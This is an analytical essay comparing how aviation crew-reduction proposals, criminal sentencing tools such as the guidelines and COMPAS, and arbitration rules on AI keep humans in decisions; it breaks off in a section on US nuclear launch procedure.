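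Boeing built some early 767s with a flight engineer's station, then converted them to two-pilot cockpits. The Australian airline Ansett, under union pressure, took its first 767s with the station in place. The 747-400 entered service in 1989 with two pilots, while earlier 747s had needed a crew of three. Engineers kept working on the older aircraft for decades after a four-month inquiry, until airlines retired the planes.

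### Two ways to fly with one pilot

The current proposals come from manufacturers. Airbus and the French business-jet maker Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022, according to Travel Tomorrow, though Forbes BiH dates their first approach to 2017. Under extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would fly alone for part of the cruise while the other slept. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot in the cockpit from take-off to landing.

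| Arrangement | Take-off and landing | Cruise | If the pilot flying collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pilots, today | Two at the controls | Two, though one may nap for up to 45 minutes | The colleague in the next seat takes over |
| Long flight with relief pilots, today | Two at the controls | Two at the controls, the others resting | The colleague in the next seat takes over |
| eMCO | Two at the controls | One, for 120 to 150 minutes at a time | An alarm wakes the colleague |
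| Single-pilot operations | One | One | Automation, a pilot on the ground or a trained person aboard takes over |

Airlines carry relief pilots on the longest flights so that two pilots are always awake at the controls. Under eMCO, a crew of two would take turns at the controls instead, saving airlines the relief pilots' wages.

EU rules require two pilots at the controls for commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. EASA expected to amend five regulations to allow extended minimum-crew operations, according to the document that set up the rulemaking, *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*. Single-pilot flying is already common in small aircraft. Regulators accept it there partly because a crash kills fewer people, according to *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck,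 2025). An airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many people. This supports the idea that a second person is kept in place when the stakes are catastrophic, although the threshold is far below the stakes of nuclear war.

An aircraft that is safe with one pilot would be close to one that needs no pilot, because it would have to cope if that pilot collapsed. If this happened just after take-off, the aircraft would have to detect it almost at once, choose an airport and land there. Rutten and colleagues conclude that it would need to be capable of autonomous flight, which would leave the pilot mostly watching and occasionally deciding what to do in unforeseen situations.

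### The European study

EASA commissioned a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study both concepts from late 2022 to 2025. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) first listed the tasks and emergencies that two pilots now handle together, then worked out how each would change if one pilot were asleep. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. They used an A320 simulator to study sleepiness and boredom, and an A350 simulator to study ordinary flying and system failures. The solo shift lasted 150 minutes, including the time the resting pilot needed to wake up and be briefed.

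#### Incapacitation

A pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation in the other pilot, according to a 1971 simulation that the study uses as its benchmark. The study found no instrument that could match a second pilot across the whole range of symptoms. Cameras and eye trackers may fail in bad light or with sunglasses, and pilots would probably refuse anything more intrusive. A flight attendant could look in every fifteen minutes but might miss a pilot who was confused rather than unconscious, and cargo flights often have no attendants.

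Sudden total collapse is very rare, but subtle incapacitation is much more common. Pilots who answered the survey reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. If that rate holds in cruise, a pilot alone for two and a half hours would be impaired on about one shift in 200 (0.002 × 2.5 = 0.005). The true figure could be much higher or lower because the survey did not define subtle incapacitation, the answers probably include ordinary tiredness, and colleagues can only report what they notice.

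Rutten and colleagues also cite US accident data for 1980 to 1989. Pilots became incapacitated 51 times on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases, all with a single pilot, and 32 deaths. This is good evidence for having a second pilot aboard, but it is much stronger evidence against single-pilot operations than against eMCO, in which a second pilot is asleep a few metres away. The charter aircraft also lacked the emergency landing systems that some small aircraft now have.

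#### Fatigue and sleep inertia

In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo shift, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Two-pilot crews get tired as well, and many survey respondents said they had dozed off on duty or seen a colleague do so. The 80% figure doesn't show how much of the fatigue came from being alone.

Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes, so the proposed procedure keeps the woken pilot away from the controls and from decisions for a fixed period. Most pilots in the A350 experiment had trouble following it, and some thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to stay out of an emergency. Crews handled an engine fire equally well with and without an interrupted rest, even though the resting pilot had been awake for less than three minutes. This result favors the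 manufacturers, but the resting pilot was already in the cockpit when the fire began, and few crews took part.

Loss of cabin pressure is harder to plan for. At 35,000 feet a person has roughly 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

#### Workload and cross-checking

Pilots flying alone rated their normal workload as comfortable, and boredom was a bigger problem than high workload. Complex failures could push the workload high, though this varied widely between crews. During a passenger's medical emergency, pilots who anticipated trouble and called their colleague early had an easier time than those who waited.

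A pilot handling a medical emergency alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned. This single error is weak evidence for needing a second pilot, since two pilots sometimes agree on the wrong airport. Software can check predictable steps, such as switch settings, but the researchers knew of no system that could check every decision a pilot makes. A person checking their own work is likely to repeat the mistake.

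The study also considered toilet breaks. Healthy pilots go slightly more than two hours between visits on average. A solo shift is longer than that, and the pilot flying would have to stay strapped in.

### The "equivalent level of safety" test

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety between eMCO and normal two-pilot flying "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA adopted the finding, but only for the current cockpit design and within the limits of the research.

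This does not show that eMCO is more dangerous. The manufacturers had promised systems to detect incapacitation and reduce workload, but did not give the researchers the details needed to judge whether those systems would work. When the burden of proof is on the proposer, missing evidence counts against the proposal. That seems reasonable when the companies hold the evidence and would profit from the change.

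The test can also mean two things. Let *r*ᵢ be the risk from hazard *i* with two pilots at the controls, and *s*ᵢ the risk from the same hazard under eMCO. An overall test requires

Σ*s*ᵢ ≤ Σ*r*ᵢ

so better automatic descents could make up for slower detection of a sick pilot. A stricter test requires *s*ᵢ ≤ *r*ᵢ for every hazard separately. EASA's definition of eMCO asks for equivalent safety overall, but the researchers worked mostly hazard by hazard and found situations in which equivalence could not be shown. They did not add up the risks, and probably could not have done so with the data available. A manufacturer could fairly ask for the overall test, but it would then have to supply the numbers.

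### EASA's timetable

The manufacturers once hoped for solo cruise flying by 2027 or 2028. In January 2025, before the study's final report that June, EASA moved its decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025). The agency also said that January that cockpits would have to change first (AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research*, 2025).

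EASA also changed the purpose of the rulemaking task from the "introduction" of eMCO to "smart cockpits", meaning new equipment to monitor pilots and reduce their workload while two of them are still flying. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Volume II* (2026) lists even this version as on hold. According to EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I* (2025), the agency expects to finish a fully revised plan towards the end of 2026, to apply from 2027. That revision is the next obvious occasion for the task to be restarted or dropped.

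In September 2026, EASA was moving towards specific rules for AI in aviation and hosting demonstrations of cockpit decision aids, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

In the United States, the FAA moved that month to stop issuing exemptions that let one pilot fly certain older Cessna Citation business jets designed for two, according to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026). The FAA cited falsified training records and an accident rate about twice that of other Citations flown by one pilot. Both groups had a single pilot, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of a second one. The FAA's reasons do suggest that permission to fly alone depends on an aircraft designed for it and on operators who follow the conditions.

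### The manufacturers' case and the unions' case

Airbus presents eMCO as a better way to organise rest. Little happens in cruise on most long flights, and a pilot who has slept well in a bunk may land the aircraft better than one who has sat awake all night. AviTrader reports the argument that the A350, and potentially the Boeing 787 and 777X, would suit cruising with one pilot at the controls because their equipment exceeds the minimum safety standards. Supporters add that airlines are short of pilots and that cockpit crews have already been shrinking for decades.

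The pilots' unions responded in *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a paper that the international federations of airline pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) submitted to the UN's aviation body, ICAO, in August 2025. The federations argue that rest in flight is often poor, that fatigue depends mainly on how airlines draw up their rosters, and that the pilot left alone gets more tired. Rutten and colleagues could not determine whether pilots would be better rested under eMCO, so neither side has established its point.

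The federations argue that airlines want eMCO to cut labour costs, and also that it would raise their costs. Both could be true if the airlines have miscalculated. The European researchers also expected no economic benefit, but they assumed that limits on pilots' duty hours would not change. The saving depends on changing those limits so that two pilots can fly a route that now needs three or four, so the assumption removes most of the reason for the proposal.

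Supporters can also reply that airlines already leave one pilot alone at the controls while the other naps or uses the toilet. But solo shifts would be routine and last up to 150 minutes, whereas a permitted nap lasts at most 45 minutes. More time alone also raises a security concern. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. EASA's plan for eMCO included mental health screening for pilots, but no screening will catch everyone.

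The federations also make the less familiar argument that junior pilots learn by talking with senior ones during quiet hours, and that eMCO would take many of those hours away. They want a stricter safety standard than EASA's. Any change to the two-pilot rule would have to improve safety, not just maintain it, so a change that only saved money would be ruled out.

After the study came out, pilots called it "a clear validation" of their concerns in a statement carried in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. The result is better described as a failure by the manufacturers to prove their case, and the pilots concede in the same statement that it is "not a final verdict".

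### What passengers think

In a 2017 survey of about 8,000 people by the bank UBS, 54% said they were unlikely to board an aircraft without a pilot and 17% said they were likely to. About half said they would not buy a ticket even if it cost less. Answers about a service that doesn't exist are a poor guide to behaviour, and people who ride driverless metros every day might once have given similar answers.

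The survey also asked about aircraft with no pilot. Passengers on an eMCO flight would still see two pilots board and could not tell whether one was asleep. Public opinion could still matter to an airline worried about its reputation, but none of the five problems EASA lists in its conclusions concerns passenger acceptance. The symbolic explanation has little support here so far.

### Why the engineer went and the second pilot stayed

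Bargaining power does not explain the difference well. ALPA was strong enough in 1981 to threaten a national stoppage, but the inquiry it got went against it. Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers in August, after the task force had reported, so the dismissals cannot explain why ALPA accepted the result. A union could keep the third seat at one airline for a while, as the Ansett engineers did. The pilots' unions have lobbied and campaigned against eMCO but have not needed to strike, because the regulator stopped pursuing it first.

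International rules slow any change. EASA wants its rules to match ICAO's, and the long flights on which eMCO would save money land in countries whose regulators would also have to accept it. But EASA gave safety reasons for stopping, and there is no sign in its account that ICAO kept it from making a change it was ready to make.

The safety test explains more, mainly because the burden of proof has moved. By 1981 the FAA had already approved the DC-9-80 for two pilots, so the union had to show that a third person was necessary. With eMCO, the manufacturers have to show that a second person at the controls is unnecessary. The jobs also differ, since the flight engineer watched machinery, which sensors and software can do well, while much of the second pilot's work is watching the other pilot. Removing the engineer also left a second pilot to take over from the first.

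Two-pilot jets had been in airline service for years when the task force compared crews. Solo cruise flying has no such record because the rules forbid it, and the rules are unlikely to change without evidence from service. EASA's answer is to try the new equipment on two-pilot flights first. That could show whether an alarm detects a drowsy pilot as quickly as a colleague does, but not how a pilot copes after two hours alone. Cargo flights would be a natural place to test this because a crash would usually kill fewer people, but they may have no cabin crew to check on the pilot.

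## Criminal sentencing and the judge

Section 2 of France's *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978* forbids courts to base any decision "involving an appraisal of human conduct" on "any automatic processing of data which describes the profile or personality" of the individual. The law makes no exception for accurate software, whereas Europe's aviation regulator would consider letting one pilot fly alone in cruise if a manufacturer could prove it safe.

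The same section barred other decisions, public and private, only from resting *solely* on such processing. An employer could therefore consult a computer profile as long as other factors also counted, whereas a judge, on a literal reading, could not rely on one even in part.

### Why France legislated so early

The law grew out of a dispute about government files, not courts. Early in 1974 the public learned of SAFARI, a plan to give each person a single identifying number across all public records. Vitalis recounts in *Informatique et liberté* that the newspaper *Le Monde* linked the name to a hunt for the French. The prime minister then barred ministries from connecting any more files without his permission and asked for an inquiry.

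That inquiry, the Commission Informatique et libertés (1975), looked for people whose freedoms computers had already harmed and found few. It recommended acting anyway, because the number of computers in French public administration had more than doubled between 1970 and 1974, the justice ministry planned automated files on prisoners, and most safeguards would take time to have any effect.

France therefore banned automated profiling in court decisions before anyone had a serious product to sell to its courts. Poor software may help explain why nobody has fought hard to repeal the ban, but it can't be the reason for it. Forteza's *Amendement no CL104* (2018) restated the rule in newer language, and the National Assembly's law committee adopted it. France has since relaxed its rules for officials, though the ban still covers courts. According to activeMind.legal's *Automated decision-making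 under French data protection law*, officials may generally automate individual administrative decisions if they give the people affected additional information.

### A sentence worked out from a table

The United States moved much further towards automatic sentencing, with written rules rather than computers. Until the 1980s a federal judge could usually choose any sentence up to the legal maximum, and appeal courts rarely interfered. In 1984 Congress created the US Sentencing Commission to write guidelines, which took effect in November 1987. The guidelines reduce most of the decision to arithmetic. A probation officer does the calculation first, and the judge settles any disputes about it.

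Suppose a man hands a bank teller a note threatening to kill her and leaves with $5,000. He later pleads guilty. He has served two earlier sentences, one of two years and one of 90 days.

1. Robbery has a base offence level of 20.
2. Robbing a bank adds 2 levels and the death threat adds another 2, which makes 24. The sum he took is too small to add anything.
3. Pleading guilty early and accepting responsibility takes off 3, which leaves 21.
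4. His two-year sentence counts for 3 criminal history points and the 90-day sentence for 2. Five points put him in Category III of six.
5. The judge finds the cell where level 21 meets Category III, which gives a range of 46 to 57 months in prison.

The full table has 43 levels and six categories, so 258 cells. This extract gives ranges in months.

| Offence level | Category I (0–1 points) | Category III (4–6 points) | Category VI (13 or more) |
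|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 30–37 | 37–46 | 63–78 |
| 21 | 37–46 | 46–57 | 77–96 |
| 24 | 51–63 | 63–78 | 100–125 |

If the man had gone to trial and lost, he would probably have stayed at level 24, and the bottom of his range would have been 17 months higher. If the note had contained no death threat, he would have ended at level 19, and the bottom of his range would have been nine months lower. A home computer from 1987 could have done all the arithmetic and table lookups. It is harder to decide what happened, such as whether an ambiguous note amounted to a death threat.

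### Binding, then advisory

At first the guidelines were close to compulsory. A judge had to sentence within the range unless the case had some feature the commission had not adequately considered. Many district judges ruled the scheme unconstitutional, and the question reached the Supreme Court in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989). John Mistretta, who had sold cocaine, argued that Congress had handed its own lawmaking power to a commission and had wrongly placed that commission in the judicial branch. The court rejected both arguments by eight votes to one. Judges kept the formal authority to pronounce every sentence, but the table now determined much of what they had previously decided themselves.

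The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker* (2005). A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine, on evidence of 92.5 grams. Given his record, the guideline range was 210 to 262 months. At sentencing, the judge found that Booker had dealt in a further 566 grams, which raised the bottom of the range to 360 months (30 years), and imposed that sentence. Five justices held that binding guidelines used in this way violated the right to a jury trial, because the judge, not the jury, had found the facts that raised the sentence.

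A different majority of five chose the remedy, which was to strike out the provision that made the guidelines binding. Judges must still calculate the range but may go outside it and explain why. The court could instead have kept the guidelines binding and required juries to find the facts, as some of the dissenters wanted. *Booker* gave judges back their discretion, but the case was about the powers of juries and did not rule that sentencing needs human judgement.

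Judges have used their freedom to sentence outside the guideline range. Before *Booker*, about seven in ten federal sentences fell within the range, and in recent years fewer than half have. Prosecutors asked for many of the sentences below the range, often to reward a defendant who had helped them.

### The judges' complaint and the reply

Many judges hated the binding guidelines. J. Lawrence Irving, a federal judge in San Diego, announced in 1990 that he was leaving the bench because of the sentences he had to impose. The guidelines treated family ties and employment as ordinarily irrelevant, although judges had long considered them. In *Fear of Judging* (1998), the law professor Kate Stith and the judge José Cabranes argued that calculation had displaced moral judgement and had moved discretion to prosecutors, whose choice of charge largely fixes the starting number in the calculation.

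Critics of the old discretion reply that it was arbitrary. Marvin Frankel, a federal judge, argued this in *Criminal Sentences* (1973) and suggested that computers might help judges think in a more orderly way. A year later, researchers sent identical case files to 50 federal judges in and around New York. For one extortion case, the harshest sentence was 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and the most lenient was three years with no fine. Paper files leave out much that a judge sees in court, but every judge got the same files, so differences between defendants can't explain the gap.

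The guidelines seem to have narrowed such differences somewhat. Stith, the critic, and two other researchers compared judges in the same courthouses before and after 1987. They estimated that the expected gap between two typical judges' average sentences fell from about 17% to about 11%. Crystal Yang, an economist and lawyer, later found that differences between judges roughly doubled after *Booker*. These studies measure how consistent sentences were across judges, not whether they were appropriate.

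Judges had no union to call a strike, and their protests did not persuade Congress, so bargaining power is a poor explanation for why they still sentence defendants.

### How COMPAS scores a defendant

Risk assessment instruments, which estimate a defendant's future behavior, entered American courts alongside the guidelines, which are based mostly on past conduct. The best known is COMPAS, sold by a company then called Northpointe. Its 137 questions cover criminal history, age, work, education, social life, drug use and beliefs, according to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* (Today's General Counsel, 2016). Staff answer some questions from records and others by interviewing the defendant.

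The company publishes little about what happens next. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in courts, report that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS point to something like a weighted sum:

*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

where each *x* is a fact about the defendant and each *w* is its weight. The software then ranks the result from 1 to 10 against a reference group. A score of 8 means that the defendant ranks above at least 70% of that group. It does not mean that he has an 80% chance of reoffending. Most instruments in use are equally old-fashioned, and the reviewers found only one that used more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

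Researchers usually measure the accuracy of risk scores with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One review of six pretrial instruments, including COMPAS, found values from 0.64 to 0.73, which makes the scores useful but far from certain. Reoffending is also hard to measure, because researchers count arrests or convictions and the police don't catch everyone.

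Instruments can treat groups unequally even when a high score means the same thing for each. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues found that white defendants who did not reoffend were half as likely as defendants of colour to have a high-risk label, as the former British justice secretary Robert Buckland, in *AI, Judges and Judgement*, recounts. Arithmetic accounts for part of this. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *t* the share of reoffenders with a high-risk label, and *v* the share of people with the label who do reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled is then

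*t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of defendants labeled high-risk reoffend and 60% of reoffenders are labeled high-risk, but half of the first group reoffends and only a fifth of the second. The label is equally reliable for both groups, yet it wrongly covers 40% of the first group's non-reoffenders and 10% of the second's. The same arithmetic applies to a judge who sorts defendants by instinct, so it is no reason to prefer a judge to an algorithm, but somebody has to choose which kind of fairness to give up.

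### What *Loomis* allowed and forbade

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the leading American decision on using risk scores at sentencing. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied it and pleaded to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and taking a car without its owner's consent. According to the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, trial judge Scott Horne cited COMPAS in describing Loomis as "an individual who is at high risk to the community" and sentenced him to six years. Loomis objected that he could not challenge a secret formula and that the formula scored men and women differently.

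The court ruled against him without dissent, but it restricted how judges may use the scores. According to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, judges may use them to identify prison-bound offenders who could safely go elsewhere, to assess whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community, and to set the terms of probation. The scores may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges should also explain that the score was one factor among many, as MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016) reported. The court required every report that contains a score to include written warnings about the tool's limits.

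It is hard to see how anyone could enforce this. A judge who reads "high risk" and then gives six years can cite the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record as the real reasons, and may believe it. Judge Horne later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the justices accepted that. Justice Abrahamson, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, wanted trial courts to set out on the record a meaningful process of reasoning about the score, which would at least give an appeal court something to examine.

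On the same facts, French rules would have barred a judge from basing any part of the sentence on the profile. Wisconsin's rules allow a judge to use it to be lenient, but in practice the judge has to state that it did not make the sentence harsher.

### What the scores did to sentences

Judges mostly did not follow the risk scores. If they had, risk assessment would have taken over much of their effective authority, whatever *Loomis* required. The fullest history comes from Virginia, where the legislature had asked whether the state could divert the least risky quarter of prison-bound drug and property offenders to other punishments. The state's sentencing commission built a points-based instrument that recommended diversion for offenders who scored below a cut-off, and courts across the state began using it around 2003.

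In a 2024 study of the results, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac used state sentencing records to compare outcomes before and after the change, and to compare offenders just on either side of the cut-off, who were otherwise much alike. Judges responded to the scores by giving shorter sentences to offenders with low scores and longer ones to those with high scores. But reoffending did not clearly fall, and judges used the scores less over time.

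Age was much of the reason judges departed from the instrument's advice. Young people reoffend more, so the instrument gave them high risk scores. Judges tend to treat youth as a reason for leniency, because a 19-year-old seems less to blame than a 40-year-old, and they continued to do so. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that judges were more lenient than the instrument advised towards people who were married or had jobs, and harsher towards black offenders.

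Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice to divert. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The simulation assumes that the people sent to prison would have reoffended at the same rate as free people with the same score. If judges imprisoned some of them for good reasons that the score missed, the increase in reoffending would have been larger.

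The Virginia evidence is old, and the instrument was simple even for its time, but later evidence supports the same conclusion. The first randomised field trial of a risk score covered 1,891 pretrial hearings. Judges who saw the score decided in line with it 70% of the time, but their rates of wrongly detaining and wrongly releasing people did not differ significantly from those of judges who had not seen it. Judges and scores often agree anyway, so the 70% figure alone overstates the score's influence.

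Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the effect of risk assessment on pretrial and sentencing decisions has been "at most modest". One of their sources, a pooled analysis of 22 observational studies, supports this less clearly than they suggest. It found that the odds of incarceration with risk assessment were 0.63 times the odds without it. If half of defendants would otherwise go to jail, about 39% would with risk assessment, which isn't a small change. A better reason to discount this result is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

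The reviewers also found no sign that judges rely too heavily on the scores. Automation bias may be a smaller danger in court than in a cockpit, since a judge decides one case at a time and has her own views about punishment. But a more accurate score will not help if judges ignore it, and research on New York bail decisions suggests that it could help if they followed it. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on past cases and estimated that following it could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. They also found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%.

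These are simulations, and nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Bail is also an unusually favourable case because the law there limited judges mostly to considering risk, whereas a sentence is also supposed to punish and deter.

### Places that went further

Chinese courts have gone further in using software to check judges. Several provinces have systems that compare a draft sentence with past sentences in similar cases and warn the judge when it falls outside the usual range. Some also alert the judge's superiors. The judge can still impose the unusual sentence, but has to justify it to people who influence her career, so the software may influence sentencing more than COMPAS did, even though it has no formal authority. The Supreme People's Court told lower courts in December 2022 that AI may assist judges but may not replace them, and that judges remain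 responsible for their decisions. There is little independent evidence on how often a warning changes a sentence.

In February 2020, courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began a pilot in which software recommended sentences for drug possession and rape, based on cases from 2014 to 2019. Judges kept most of their authority in practice. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, found that they followed the recommendation in about a third of the cases it examined. Some judges gave shorter sentences because of mitigating circumstances, and others gave longer ones because they thought the recommended term too weak a deterrent.

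Estonia often appears on such lists by mistake. Buckland repeats a 2019 press report that Estonia's justice ministry was exploring "robot judges" for small claims. The ministry later denied developing them.

Speed cameras are the exception. In England a camera records the car, the police write to the registered keeper, and the driver usually accepts a £100 fine and three penalty points, or takes a course instead. A court hears the case only if the driver contests or ignores it. This is close to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the punishment takes effect unless someone objects. France has run a national system of automated speeding fines since 2003. Its 1978 rule doesn't apply, because a camera measures a car's speed and doesn't profile anyone's personality.

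Legislators sometimes allow automated punishment even when the stakes are high. Drivers can lose their licences through penalty points in both England and France, but the procedures differ. In England, a driver who reaches 12 points within three years normally goes before a magistrates' court, which can decline to disqualify him if losing his licence would cause exceptional hardship. In France, the interior ministry cancels the licence of a driver who has lost all his points, and a judge becomes involved only if he challenges it. A driver who loses his licence can lose his job in either country, but whether he sees a judge first depends on whether the law calls the loss a sentence or an administrative measure.

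England has also gone some way towards automatic conviction. A 2022 Act provides for defendants to plead guilty online to certain minor offences and receive a standard penalty with no magistrate involved. Buckland suggests that a trained clerk or a sophisticated algorithm could handle thousands of formulaic matters. He also thinks a good judge needs intuition and emotional intelligence, which is compatible with his suggestion if most court work is routine.

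### Arbitrators in California and Quebec

California passed the first American statute on this subject in 2026, and it does not cover judges. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI and from relying on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties. Lawyers may not delegate the practice of law to generative AI. For the courts, the Act requires only that the Judicial Council, which sets rules for California's courts, review its existing standard on generative AI. Legislators removed a provision in an earlier version that would have made judges disclose whether they had relied on AI in reaching a ruling.

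One possible reason for restricting arbitrators but not judges is that the Judicial Council already regulates judges. Another is that a party who loses in court can usually appeal, whereas an arbitrator's award is normally final.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and may cause trouble for an existing service, the American Arbitration Association's "AI Arbitrator". If both sides agree, the system drafts the award in construction disputes decided on documents alone, and a person reviews the draft and revises it if necessary, according to Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026). The law firm considers it an open question whether this review will satisfy legislatures and courts that want a human decision.

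The Quebec Superior Court had already annulled an arbitration award on similar grounds in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A care home had claimed about $1.2 million for beds it kept available for 23 months. The arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late, in an award that cited legal writings and cases that did not exist. Ziegler and Cyr (2026), in *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities*, describe these as "likely" the work of AI, so the court inferred the delegation to AI from the false citations.

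Quebec courts may not review whether an arbitrator got the law right. Judge Martin Sheehan rejected the care home's argument that the deadline itself was contrary to public policy, but annulled the award because the procedure was defective. He reasoned that the parties had chosen this arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to that arbitrator's decision. He accepted that arbitrators may use research assistants, clerks and reliable AI tools if they remain responsible for the reasons. The invented authorities were central to this award, and the parties had to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*.

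The new arbitrator could properly dismiss the claim again. The parties were therefore entitled to a person's decision even if the outcome was the same. This is a very clear example of a rule that doesn't depend on accuracy.

Some of the judgment's general remarks about AI are weaker. It describes computer programs as following fixed logic to a predetermined result, and as too rigid for discretionary decisions. This description fits a sentencing table better than a language model, which has the opposite fault of answering the same question differently on different days.

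### Language models beside judges

Researchers have begun to give language models the same cases as real judges. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago repeated other researchers' experiment on 31 US federal judges. Each judge had decided an appeal in a fictional war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court. The judges responded to sympathy and hardly at all to precedent. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did the reverse, and changing its instructions did not make it behave like the judges.

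In a follow-up, the same pair gave GPT-5 a dispute about which state's law governed a car accident. The model gave what they considered the legally correct answer every time, while federal judges had done so about half the time.

These results could support either replacing judges or keeping them, depending on whether sympathy is a mistake. Neither experiment involved sentencing, where the law encourages some sympathy. The judges also knew that nobody would go to prison, so they may have taken less care than usual.

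### The case for a human judge

A defendant is owed reasons for the decision. Sheehan's judgment adds that writing them improves the decision, because judges often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. A person who signs a machine's draft loses that check. But judges' stated reasons are not always their real ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research in which judges said they weighed many factors in setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In another experiment, a two-factor rule best explained the bail decisions of three-quarters of the participants. A published points scale is more open than such decisions, since a defendant can check the addition. The demand for reasons is therefore a good argument against a secret formula like the one in COMPAS, but a weaker one against machines in general.

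Mercy is harder to automate because a judge can notice remorse or an unusual family tragedy that no questionnaire covers. A study of 62 bail judges found that a minority made better decisions than an algorithm when they overruled it, apparently because they picked up relevant details in the case file. Others jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicts little. Discretion also allowed Virginia's judges to spare the young and to be harsher towards black offenders. Buckland cites one American judge who granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another who granted it to 88%. Anyone who defends discretion as mercy has to accept much of this error, bias and inconsistency, or find a way to identify the useful exceptions in advance, which nobody has yet done.

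One argument for leaving sentencing to judges is that they are accountable. American judges can't be sued for their rulings, however bad, so fear of liability can't be what keeps the decision with them. But they sit in public under their own names, higher courts can reverse them, and in many states voters can remove them. Someone also has to decide how much risk justifies prison, which is a question of values that data can't settle. When a company sets the line between medium and high risk, it answers part of that question with none of these checks. A legislature could set the line openly instead, and Congress did something similar when it approved the guidelines, so accountability doesn't strictly require a judge in every case.

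Constitutions commonly reserve the power to convict and punish to courts, so replacing judges might require a constitutional amendment, whereas replacing train drivers requires funding. This probably explains much of why judges still decide sentences, but it doesn't justify it, since a constitution can protect a bad arrangement. The protection is also limited. It didn't stop Congress from binding judges to a sentencing table for 17 years, and it doesn't cover penalties that a legislature has classed as administrative.

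## Nuclear launch and the human order

An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement, whereas a federal judge must calculate the guideline range before sentencing and can be reversed by a higher court. Officers may refuse an order they believe is illegal, but neither the defense secretary nor Congress can veto a strike. Machines do most of the work before and after the president's decision.

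### From warning to launch

In some crises, leaders may have days or weeks to consider using nuclear weapons, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) by Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. They have only minutes for a launch under attack, which means firing after warning of an incoming strike and before it lands. The table shows the American sequence in that case.

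| Step | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites sense the heat of rocket engines within about a minute | Operators watch the results |
| Assessment | Software estimates the missiles' tracks and targets; ground radars add data several minutes later | Warning officers check the sensors and report how confident they are |
| Briefing | Secure lines connect the commanders | Commanders find the president and explain a set of prepared options |
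| Decision | Nothing | The president chooses an option and proves his identity with a code |
| Order | Equipment encrypts and transmits a short message | Officers at the Pentagon or another command post compose it |
| Launch | Missiles fly themselves to stored targets | Crews check the message against sealed codes and turn their keys |

A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Suppose that detection takes 1 minute, assessment 3, and finding and briefing the president 4. Sending the order, launching the missiles and getting them safely away might take another 10. That leaves the president

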